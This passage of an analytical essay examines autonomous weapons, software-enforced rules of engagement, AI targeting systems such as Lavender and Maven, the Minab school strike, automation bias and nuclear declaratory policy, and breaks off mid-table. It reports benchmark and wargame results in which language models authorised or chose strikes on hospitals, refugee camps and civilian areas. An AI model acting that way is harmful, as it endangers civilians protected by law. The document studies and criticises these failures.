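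Devitt cites a review by the physician Sean Morrison, which found extensive evidence that care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter. Decisions near the end of life change quickly with the patient's condition, and few conversations are detailed enough to cover what actually happens. War is at least as unpredictable. Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to a small set of functions, and that it will not depart from what was agreed.

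The reply is reasonable for a torpedo sent against a particular warship, which is one of Devitt's less controversial examples. It is weaker for a machine searching for fighters in a town, where many more situations are possible. The analogy with care directives also fails in two ways. A doctor or relative at the bedside interprets the directive and can notice that it doesn't fit the situation, while the machine has only the text. And patients make decisions about their own bodies, whereas the commander authorises the deaths of people who haven't consented.

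The directive could still improve accountability. Devitt argues that a commander who received only partial information could not be morally responsible for what followed. An investigator could use the simulation record to see what the commander knew about the machine's faults before signing.

### Rules of engagement that software enforces

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposed a legal and technical architecture for AI systems of all kinds and included a section on defence. A register would tie every autonomous system to a legally responsible person or organisation. Officers would write the rules of engagement and the mission plan as clauses, each pairing a paragraph of ordinary language with a rule that a computer can execute. A component called the legal interlock would test each act against these clauses before the machine performed it.

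Arkin's governor either permits an attack or blocks it. The interlock can also refer a doubtful act to a named officer, and for some types of attack it can require separate approval from several officers. If the machine loses its radio link, it keeps following the clauses it already has, and its authority ends when it reaches the plan's limits on area, time or target type. The system records each decision and the orders in force at the time.

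Blycha and colleagues describe this as judgement written in advance, and compare it to an investor setting the prices at which to buy and sell shares. They accept that the clauses do not constrain anything the drafters left out. In the flood example, an interlock would permit the attack for the same reason the governor would, unless a clause referred unusual convoys to an officer and the machine could tell that this one was unusual. The referral would also need a working radio link.

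The architecture relies on checks that fail independently. If each of three checks misses one unlawful attack in ten, and their errors are unrelated, only one in a thousand gets past all three. If all three rely on the same mistaken identification, one in ten can get past them. Blycha and colleagues recognise this problem and would use different software and organisations for different checks, but those organisations can still receive the same bad intelligence.

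They illustrate the military version with an imaginary search-and-rescue drone and leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. Their proposal to turn a commander's intent into clauses also needs more explanation, because intent matters most when the plan no longer fits the situation, which is when clauses written to carry out the plan are least likely to help.

Another approach keeps the rules in ordinary language and has a language model apply them. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) lists ten rules of engagement for guarding a checkpoint, none of which operators can override. The software retrieves the relevant rules, one model uses them to plan the response, and a second model checks the plan against them. One rule forbids lethal or violent force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent, and another requires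 defensive monitoring if intent is ambiguous.

These rules are machine-readable, but several are not explicit criteria, because they don't specify what evidence confirms intent or when intent counts as ambiguous. The model has to decide that each time. The rules can also conflict. One limits the machine to observing and reporting if it suspects that noncombatants are present. Noncombatants are nearly always present at a checkpoint on a busy road, so, read literally, this rule would stop the machine from using force there even against a confirmed attacker.

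### Tests of language models on targeting law

A language model's knowledge of the law of war matters if it is to apply such rules or help a commander apply them. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Each model recommended a course of action for each scenario, and the researchers measured how often its recommendations complied with the scenario's legal constraints.

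| Models tested in early 2026 | Compliance with legal constraints |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% |
| Three large models with downloadable weights | 75.6% to 82.2% |
| Three small models that run on a laptop | 31.0% to 38.5% |
| The same small models, heavily compressed | 7.5% to 14.5% |

Developers have released stronger models since, so the top scores are probably out of date. The gap between large and small models matters more for weapons, because a drone that has lost its radio link can use only the model it carries. The small models often authorised strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that the law protected these places. The best models made subtler mistakes, such as misjudging proportionality when an attack had several aims. Disproportionate force was the largest category of violation, at 38 per cent of the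 total.

Models that mentioned more of the relevant constraints violated fewer of them. Li and colleagues conclude that models violate constraints mainly because they fail to identify them, not because they identify and then ignore them. The pattern fits that explanation, although stronger models may simply be better at both identifying constraints and complying with them. If the conclusion is right, adding a governor would help less than it might seem, because a rule that protects hospitals has no effect when the software that describes the scene has not reported a hospital.

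A model's refusal rate was a poor guide to its compliance. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4 per cent of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1 per cent, but Claude complied more often. All three commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet Union, although the violence was similar.

The scores depend on the marking scheme. Three experts in military law turned each legal principle, including proportionality, into a checklist. Experts disagree widely about how many civilian deaths are acceptable, so another three might have written different checklists, which might have changed the scores. Three of the nine language models being tested then used the checklists to mark the answers. Blycha and colleagues cite research showing that language models recognise their own answers and score them more favourably, and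 majority voting only partly removes that bias.

An earlier paper, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), simulated 90 conflicts, 30 for each of three models. In each run, one model played all six countries for 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per country each turn from a list of 30. The list included strikes on a hospital, a refugee camp and three other civilian targets. At least one country attacked a civilian target in about a sixth of the runs with Gemini-2.5, a third with GPT-4o and two thirds with LLaMA-3.1.

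LLaMA-3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per run, out of at most 252 actions, so these choices were rare but hard to rule out. The models also chose more harmful strikes as the conflicts went on. The average expected death toll of a strike on a civilian target, or on a dual-use target such as a power station that serves both civilians and the military, rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Drinkall warns that the death tolls are rough approximations, useful for comparing models rather than for predicting real harm.

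A simple governor would have prevented every strike on a civilian target, because the list named each target and one line of code could have blocked the five civilian ones. Where reliable labels exist, a fixed prohibition is safer than a model's general knowledge of the law, but in a real war someone or something has to attach the labels first.

### Whether a machine need only outperform soldiers

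Arkin argues that a machine could make mistakes and still be acceptable if it behaved better than human soldiers in comparable circumstances, because fewer civilians would then die. A machine doesn't get angry or frightened, and it doesn't have to protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure of a target. It could combine more information more quickly than a person, and it need not reject evidence that contradicts its expectations, as the crew of the *Vincennes* may have done. It could also report abuses by the soldiers around it.

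His evidence about soldiers comes mainly from a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. About 10 per cent of soldiers and marines reported mistreating noncombatants, defined as hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Seventeen per cent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Fifty-five per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of marines agreed that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants.

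Arkin is right that perfection is the wrong standard. If a machine killed far fewer civilians by mistake, insisting on human decisions would lead to more civilian deaths and would need a strong reason. But the survey mostly records attitudes and abuses such as beatings, and does not show how often soldiers attack the wrong target. A machine that never abuses prisoners may still mistake a farmer for a fighter. Arkin also compares real soldiers with a machine that did not yet exist, and concedes that it was too early to tell whether the project would succeed.

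Some of the worst errors do not fit his explanation of why people fail. The crews watching the car in Kabul were in no physical danger from it and had eight hours to think. Fear also played no part when the Patriot software made the same kind of mistake, classifying a British Tornado as a missile because its criteria were too broad.

Arkin lists reasons why people kill civilians in war, such as revenge, recklessness and the belief that killing them will help win the war. He regards such thinking as alien to artificial intelligence. A program can remove a soldier's desire for revenge from the decision to fire. But if its programmers wrote a policy of punishing a population into the rules, the program would carry it out, whereas a soldier might refuse such an order.

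The comparison also omits a third option, which is to fit a governor to a weapon that a person fires, so that a shot needs both the person's decision and the program's permission. The governor would block some attacks that an angry or mistaken soldier would have made, and the soldier could still hold fire in cases the programmers did not foresee. This arrangement would give up the speed that makes autonomous weapons attractive against missiles, and it would not help when both the person and the program relied on the same false report. For slower attacks, it offers much of the restraint that Arkin wants, and nobody would first have to show that a machine can recognise a combatant as well as a soldier can.

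## Target lists made by software and approved by people

Arkin's governor can only refuse a target that something else has proposed. By contrast, the targeting software that armies now use on a large scale proposes targets, which a person can refuse. These decision-support systems may pick out vehicles in satellite images, rank buildings by their likely military use, or estimate whether a particular man is a fighter.

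Engineers can build the last kind by training it on examples. They give the software data about people whom analysts already believe to be fighters, and it finds patterns in things like whom they phone and how often they move house. It then scores everyone else on how closely they fit those patterns. An officer sets a cut-off, and everyone who scores above it goes on the list.

The cut-off is an explicit criterion in a narrow sense, since two people will agree that a score of 83 is above a cut-off of 80. But nobody wrote down the conditions that produced the 83, and no commander approved them. If a written order allowed officers to put a man forward as a target because he had changed phones twice and shared a chat group with a fighter, a lawyer could read it and object. The same two facts can raise a man's score above the cut-off, and officers can then put him forward without anyone having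 written that rule down.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The best-known example is Lavender, which the Israeli military used in Gaza after the attack of 7 October 2023. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the magazine +972 that relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Fortune (2024) cautioned that nobody had verified the sources' account.

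According to those officers, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Signs that raised the score included being in a chat group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. One source said the training examples included employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom he did not regard as fighters. The program also picked out police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a militant's name or used his old phone.

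At its longest, the list contained about 37,000 people. One source told Abraham that the number changed depending on how broadly officers defined a Hamas operative. A broader definition added more police and civil defence workers.

The sources said that early in the war the army let officers adopt the list without examining the raw intelligence behind each name. Longreads (2024) quotes one who spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man, and called the human role a "rubber stamp". The armed groups had no women fighters, so a woman on the list was an obvious mistake. The check would not have caught a man listed by mistake, such as a teacher who had a militant's old phone.

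The Conversation describes two other programs that worked alongside Lavender. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposed buildings rather than people, "almost automatically" according to an earlier +972 report. Where's Daddy? tracked people from Lavender's list and alerted the military when they went home, often to their families. With this tracking and the high casualty limits that officers reportedly had at the time, an error in the list could kill a whole household.

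The Israeli military (IDF) rejects this account. Its statement, IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, not a list of people its forces may attack. It says Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to research. Under the procedures it describes, the analyst must independently examine the basis for each suggestion, an intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike. Each attack also requires a separate proportionality assessment. In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one.

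According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan similarly regard the tools as only a "very preliminary" part of targeting. UPI (2024) questioned how much difference it makes to call such a tool a "database". Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, so a database of supposed Hamas members is in effect a list of potential targets.

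Much of both accounts could be true, because the IDF describes what its procedures require, while Abraham's sources describe what they did in the first weeks of a war. A rule that analysts must examine each case independently does not show that they had time to do so. The accounts do contradict each other on whether Lavender predicted who was a fighter. The most useful evidence about how the review worked would be how long analysts spent on each suggestion and how many they rejected, but the IDF's statement gives no figures for either.

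### What "90 per cent accurate" can mean

Abraham's sources said that the army approved wide use of Lavender after a check found it 90 per cent accurate. That figure is consistent with a list that has few civilians on it or one that is mostly civilians.

Suppose that 1,000,000 adults live in a territory and 30,000 of them are fighters. A program correctly flags 90 per cent of the fighters, which is 27,000 people, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 970,000 adults, which is 9,700 civilians. More than a quarter of the people on the list are then civilians. If the program wrongly flags 10 per cent of the civilians, the list contains 97,000 of them, more than three for every fighter listed.

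| What the program gets right | Fighters listed | Civilians listed | Civilians as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the people on the list are fighters | 27,000 | 3,000 | 10% |
| It finds 90% of fighters and clears 99% of everyone else | 27,000 | 9,700 | 26% |
| It finds 90% of fighters and clears 90% of everyone else | 27,000 | 97,000 | 78% |

Someone could describe any of these programs as 90 per cent accurate. The share of all people whom a program classifies correctly is an even worse guide, because a program that flagged nobody would be right about 97 per cent of the population and would find no fighters.

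Ynetnews reports that the intelligence unit reached its figure by checking a random sample of Lavender's predictions. That suggests the figure has the meaning in the first row, so about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list would have been there by mistake. The Lieber Institute likewise writes that the system may have misidentified thousands of civilians. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* instead gives Lavender a "10% false positive rate", which in statistics has the meaning in the third row. That cannot be right if the program scored nearly every adult in Gaza, because such a rate would have put far more than 37,000 people on the list.

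Even the more favourable reading depends on what the checkers compared the names with. If they counted anyone on Hamas's payroll as a correct match, each civil servant on the list would have raised the accuracy figure, even though the law protects those who take no part in the fighting. If they relied on the same phone records as the program, they would also have tended to confirm its mistakes.

A sample also shows how accurate the list is only at the cut-off used when the sample was drawn. Suppose officers in the example lower the cut-off to get more targets. The program now finds 95 per cent of fighters but wrongly flags 3 per cent of civilians, so the list contains 28,500 fighters and 29,100 civilians. Compared with the second row of the table, that adds 1,500 fighters and 19,400 civilians. About 13 of every 14 new names are civilians, even though the software has not changed. Setting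 the cut-off is therefore a decision about how many civilians to put at risk, much like setting a casualty threshold, but it can look like a technical adjustment.

An army that kept sampling the list would notice such a change. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no sign that anyone had a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

### Maven and the war on Iran

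The main American system began in 2017 as Project Maven, a narrow experiment in searching drone footage for objects analysts might miss. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) recounts that Google, the first contractor, declined to renew its contract after more than 3,000 employees protested in 2018. The software company Palantir later became the main contractor. Its Maven Smart System combines more than 150 sources of data, including satellite images, intelligence reports and troop positions, and shows commanders possible targets and ways to strike them.

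The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era* cites reports that Palantir's software can rank targets, recommend weapons based on available stocks, and use automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. Anthropic's language model, Claude, was built into the system during the war, although Anthropic was by then in dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use. A Pentagon official said in September 2026 that more than 100,000 people use Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Republic World put the number at more than 20,000 in mid-2025.

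The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI had done work in seconds that once took hours or days. Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, recounts this in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* and adds that speed also protected aircrews. Warnings that used to take 20 or 30 minutes to reach the cockpit arrived in two or three seconds.

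The Pentagon has not published the time between a target's appearance in the system and its approval, which is the relevant measure of how long people had to review it. A thousand strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that rate does not measure review time, because many people can work at the same time and staff prepared the first day's list before the war began. A headquarters could have spent weeks on each building and still struck them all in one night.

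Cooper also said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, doubts that humans can exercise this authority meaningfully at such a pace. He told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that operators have very little time to review the intelligence. He added that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible.

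### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). O'Connor gives 156 dead, 120 of them children, and Iranian state media reported 168 dead.

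Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of an American Tomahawk, a missile that Iran does not possess. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images show that a wall separated it from the compound by 2017, and that in 2018 it had brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

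A fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council concluded in September 2026 that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile (Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. In its view, the United States knew of a substantial risk that it was attacking a civilian object and acted recklessly (The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). The White House and the State Department rejected the report, which is not legally binding.

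The explanation of how the school became a target comes mostly from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's own investigation, who spoke to reporters. They described several failures:

- The military's main intelligence database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to that database.
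- The order for a massive first strike shortened the time for finalising targets. Staff used Maven to do in minutes much of the work that had taken hours in past conflicts.
- Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence.
- Nobody from the civilian harm team reviewed the site. Central Command had cut that team from ten people to one, and commanders had also decided not to involve it in planning.

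The UN mission also reported that the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This is compatible with the officials' account, because the database listed the building as a military facility, which would have made a report of a commander there more believable.

Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts confirmed to the Los Angeles Times that the government has primary responsibility for the data. Palantir may be right about the contract, but if the staff thought the software was checking the intelligence, and Palantir thought the staff were, nobody was checking it. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for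 errors and disqualifying facts, and it has reportedly caught some.

As of 26 November 2026, the Pentagon had not published its findings. Officials described the investigation as nearly complete for several months, but a Pentagon official said in October that it was still under way. Advisers to Hegseth had told staff they intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would require the Pentagon to release the report.

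No public evidence shows that software independently chose the school. The false record was years old, and people have made the same kind of mistake without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade partly because military databases still showed it at its old address. Maven seems to have made the error less likely to be caught, because staff spent less time on each target and some trusted the software to do the checking.

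A simple written rule might have helped more than a better general instruction to be careful. One such rule would be "Do not approve a fixed target unless an analyst has compared its description with an image from the last 90 days," which a person could easily follow and software could easily enforce. The American casualty estimation method already requires an analyst to warn the commander about older images. It is not publicly known whether anyone did so at Minab.

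### Experiments on automation bias

Expecting Maven to flag bad intelligence fits what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it, or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured how often people miss events that a computer fails to report and how often they follow its wrong recommendations. They asked students to monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation. All the students had gauges that were always correct, and some also had a computer that pointed out events and recommended actions. The computer was usually right, but it failed to report some events. Students without the computer noticed 97 per cent of those events, compared with 59 per cent for students who had it. When the computer recommended a wrong action,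 students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although their gauges contradicted it.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied who is most susceptible to automation bias. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make them more likely to over-rely on AI. But the researchers measured participants' knowledge of AI rather than assigning it, so something else about the better-informed participants may explain part of the difference.

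In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues tested how a robot's advice affected decisions to kill. Participants saw a quick series of aerial images, each with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. They then saw one of the images without its symbol, identified it from memory as enemy or civilian, and chose whether to fire a missile. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, most participants reversed their decision, although the researchers had told them that it could be wrong. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing.

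None of these participants was a trained analyst with a real target, and a professional who had seen the system fail might be harder to sway. The task in the last experiment was also so difficult that it was reasonable for participants to doubt their own memories. But analysts face pressures that the volunteers did not. An intelligence officer quoted by Ynetnews recalled constant demands for more targets, and such demands discourage analysts from disagreeing with a program that supplies targets.

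### When approval counts as judgement

An officer who approves a target exercises judgement only if they could have rejected it for a good reason. The officer needs enough time, information that does not come from the software, and a real power to refuse.

The time an officer needs depends on what is still uncertain. Twenty seconds may be enough to confirm that a vehicle in open desert is a tank, but nobody can establish in that time whether a man with a militant's old phone is a militant. Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes one person about 206 hours. At an hour each, it takes roughly 20 years of full-time work, or one year for 20 analysts. An army can do this if it decides to, though it would have to accept a slower campaign. Extra time does not guarantee a good decision. The watchers in Kabul had eight hours and still got it wrong.

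Independent information matters because a reviewer who sees only the program's summary will usually repeat its mistakes. If a fifth of the civilians on the list of 27,000 fighters and 9,700 civilians are women, checking each target's sex removes 1,940 civilians and leaves 7,760. Suppose instead that analysts look at separate evidence, such as recent surveillance or a human source, and clear nine in ten of the civilians but also wrongly clear one in ten of the fighters. The list shrinks to 24,300 fighters and 970 civilians, and the civilians' share falls from 26 per cent to 4 per cent.

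Brennan argues that analysts must know when to question the machine's recommendations. A score alone doesn't give them enough information to do this, but a display could also show the age of the newest image, the sources behind a classification and any note that contradicted it. The 2019 note about the school would have been useful to the people finalising the target list if it had appeared beside the target.

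It is hard to observe whether an officer is really free to refuse a target. The officer may have formal authority to refuse but know that a refusal will need a written explanation and an approval won't. If the officer rejects a real fighter who later kills someone, colleagues can point out that the software was right, whereas the mistake of approving a civilian can be partly attributed to the software. A low rate of refusals could mean that the list is good or that nobody is really checking it.

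Armed forces could test how well reviewers catch mistakes by adding known false targets to the queue, such as a clinic labelled as a military site, and removing them before any strike. Human approval adds a great deal if reviewers catch 45 out of 50, but almost nothing if they catch two, whatever the procedures require. The test would have to include the kinds of mistakes the software makes, since reviewers who reliably spot a woman's name on a list of men may still miss a school with a military label.

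Such tests cover only the errors someone thought to plant, so armies also need to find out what happened after real strikes. Larry Lewis, a civilian harm researcher, told O'Connor that the greatest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, whether it came from a human or a machine. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and software that copies existing procedures can produce the same errors faster.

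## The conditions states give for using nuclear weapons

Governments with nuclear weapons publish some of the conditions under which they might use them. They write these statements, known as declaratory policy, mainly to influence other countries, whereas rules of engagement instruct their own troops. A government may deliberately keep its declaratory policy vague so that enemies are unsure which actions would lead it to use nuclear weapons, but vague rules of engagement would confuse the soldiers who have to follow them.

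### Promises not to go first

A no-first-use pledge is a promise to use nuclear weapons only after an enemy has used them. China has had one since its first nuclear test in 1964. In October 2026 its disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told the United Nations that the promise applied at any time and under any circumstances and would not change, according to Xinhua's *中国裁军大使：反对一些国家歪曲抹黑中国核政策* (2026). China also promises unconditionally never to use nuclear weapons, or threaten to use them, against countries that have none.

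China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first comes close to an explicit criterion, because seismic and radiation sensors around the world would normally show whether a nuclear explosion had taken place before China fired. It is unclear how the pledge applies in some cases, such as when an enemy has destroyed Chinese nuclear missiles with conventional bombs, or has launched a nuclear missile that has not yet landed.

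Outsiders also cannot verify in advance that China would keep its no-first-use pledge. *China defends nuclear policy amid scrutiny of arsenal expansion* (Mahmud, 2026) cites estimates by SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, that China had 620 warheads in January 2026, 20 more than a year earlier. SIPRI also estimates that China had loaded hundreds of missiles into three new silo fields. A country that plans only to retaliate needs enough weapons for some to survive an attack, but the same missiles would make a first strike easier. The Soviet Union made a no-first-use pledge in 1982, yet Warsaw Pact documents that came to light after the Cold War included plans for early nuclear strikes in Europe. Russia dropped the pledge in 1993.

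Under the no-first-use policy its government published in January 2003, India would use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack on its territory or on its forces anywhere, except that it keeps the option of using them in response to a major biological or chemical attack. Inspectors could test samples for nerve agent, but Indian leaders would decide whether the attack was "major". In 2019 the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said that India had kept to no first use so far and that what happened in future would depend on circumstances.

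Pakistan has made no such promise. In an interview published in 2002, Khalid Kidwai, the general who then ran the organisation in charge of its nuclear weapons, told Italian researchers that Pakistan might use them if India conquered a large part of its territory, destroyed a large part of its forces, strangled its economy or destabilised it politically. He gave no figures for these conditions.

### Russia's list of conditions

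President Vladimir Putin approved Russia's current nuclear deterrence policy on 19 November 2024. The official English text is the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024). The policy replaced a version from June 2020, which CNA translated as *Foundations of State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2020).

| Condition | June 2020 | November 2024 | What outsiders could check |
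|---|---|---|---|
| Missile attack | Reliable information that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russia or its allies | Unchanged | Whether anyone launched missiles, if they have warning satellites |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Use on the territory of Russia or its allies | Also use against Russian forces or facilities abroad | A nuclear explosion, easily; a chemical attack and its author, with more difficulty |
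| Attack on critical state or military sites | If losing them could disrupt Russia's nuclear response | Nearly unchanged | The damage, but not its effect on the nuclear forces |
| Conventional aggression | If it puts "the very existence of the state" in jeopardy | If it creates a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus | That fighting is under way, but not whether the threat is critical |
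| Air attack | Not listed | Reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross Russia's border | The crossing, but not what counts as "massive" |

The biggest change concerns conventional war, where the 2024 wording covers more cases because a country can lose a province and continue to exist. But in both versions, Russia only reserves the right to use nuclear weapons, and the president decides whether to exercise it, so meeting a condition does not commit Russia to using them.

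When Putin approved Russia's new nuclear doctrine, Ukrainian troops held part of Russia's Kursk region. In June 2025 Ukraine hit nuclear-capable bombers at Russian air bases with drones launched from lorries inside Russia. A lawyer could argue that the occupation critically threatened Russia's territorial integrity and that the drone attack damaged sites its nuclear forces needed. The condition on air attacks did not literally apply, because the drones took off on the Russian side of the border. Russia did not use nuclear weapons in response to either the occupation or the drone attack.

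Russian officials have described the threshold differently in recent months. In July 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the policy extremely clear. *Песков* (Keskin, 2026) quotes him as saying that Russia would use nuclear weapons if something threatened the state's very existence, and otherwise not, which is the old test from 2020. By October he was emphasising territorial integrity, according to Govorit Moskva's *Песков* (2026). In November Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy head of Russia's Security Council, wrote that the policy allowed a preventive nuclear strike if the country faced "unacceptable damage", as Ta Nea's *Προειδοποίηση Μεντβέντεφ* (2026) reported. The 2024 text uses that phrase for what Russia must be able to inflict on an enemy, and does not include it among the conditions for use.

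In another example, covered in Kommersant's *Песков* (2026), Russia's embassy in Ireland threatened nuclear use over a possible blockade of Kaliningrad, a Russian region between Poland and Lithuania. Peskov then denied that Russia intended to use nuclear weapons. The 2024 text lists cutting off part of Russia's territory among the dangers that nuclear deterrence should counter, but not among the conditions for use. A blockade would meet those conditions only if Putin judged that it amounted to armed aggression and that the threat was critical.

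### "Extreme circumstances"

The United States, Britain and France use a much shorter formula. The Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* states that the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances" to defend its vital interests or those of its allies and partners. It says these circumstances could include, but are not limited to, significant non-nuclear attacks on civilians, infrastructure, nuclear forces, or the systems that command those forces and warn of attack.

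The 2010 review had also used the words "extreme circumstances", but the Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that the examples added in 2018 greatly changed what they could cover. Outsiders could establish that a cyberattack had cut off a city's electricity, but the president would decide whether the attack was significant enough to qualify. The Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) is no more precise. It defines a strategic attack as a nuclear attack of any size or a "significant, high-consequence" non-nuclear attack with "strategic-level effect".

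The United States promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear countries that belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and comply with their obligations. This part of American policy is easier to check than the rest because membership is public and international inspectors report on compliance, although the United States makes its own assessment. In its 2018 review, it also reserved the right to adjust the promise if non-nuclear weapons become more dangerous.

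The 2018 wording is still current. In March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators that he planned no new formal review and thought the earlier declaratory policy "very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026). Nuclear planning is changing even though the public wording is not. In August Colby and the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, previewed a review that favours more options for limited nuclear strikes. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) reports that they left open whether the new weapons would be used to start a nuclear exchange or to respond to one.

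Britain would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances of self-defence, including the defence of its NATO allies, and is openly ambiguous about when, how and on what scale it would use them. France reserves its weapons to defend its vital interests, which its presidents decline to define. It also keeps the option of a single nuclear warning shot if an enemy misjudges where those interests begin. In July 2025 the two governments jointly declared that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response from both. They did not specify what makes a threat extreme or whether the response would be nuclear.

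### Commitment and calculated ambiguity

A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if the enemy can retaliate, because carrying it out could destroy the country that made it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling's answer to this problem was commitment, which means arranging matters beforehand so that backing down would be worse than going ahead. A leader who publicly promises to respond to a particular act stakes the country's reputation on doing so, and a more exact promise is harder to explain away afterwards.

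An exact promise also shows the enemy what it can safely do. Schelling compared the result to a child told not to go in the water, who first sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades a little deeper. An army can likewise take one village at a time if no single village is worth a nuclear war.

Governments that keep their conditions vague hope to deter smaller acts of aggression as well. The 2018 review gives this as a reason to "retain some ambiguity" about what would lead to a nuclear response. Vagueness also lets a leader back down with less embarrassment. Yet *US May Consider Nuclear Response to 'Extreme' Non-Nuclear Attack* (2018) reports that Patrick Shanahan, then the deputy defence secretary, defended the review's new examples on the opposite ground, telling reporters that "this clarification is stabilizing". The Pentagon wanted adversaries to know that certain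 attacks were especially dangerous to attempt, without concluding that all others were safe.

The usual example of success is the 1991 Gulf War. President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein of the "strongest possible response" if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons. His secretary of state, James Baker, later wrote that he had deliberately left the impression that the response might be nuclear, although Bush had already decided against using nuclear weapons. Iraq did not use chemical weapons against the coalition. But Bush gave the same warning against destroying Kuwait's oil fields, and Iraqi troops still set fire to more than 600 wells. Saddam may have held back his chemical weapons for other reasons, such as fear that American troops would march on Baghdad.

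In a 2000 article, the political scientist Scott Sagan called the danger in such warnings a commitment trap. If a leader makes even a vague threat as a bluff and it fails, the leader faces pressure to carry it out so that the next threat will be believed.

### An example with payoffs

Suppose an attacker can seize a border town, half a province or the whole province, which are worth 1, 4 and 10 points. A nuclear response would cost the attacker 100 points and wipe out the gain. If the attacker thinks the chance of that response is p,

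expected payoff = gain × (1 − p) − 100 × p

The defender can either promise a nuclear response if and only if it loses the whole province, or threaten one in "extreme circumstances". The table gives the probability that the attacker assigns to a nuclear response, followed by the expected payoff.

| Attack | Clear promise | Vague threat, cautious attacker | Vague threat, bold attacker |
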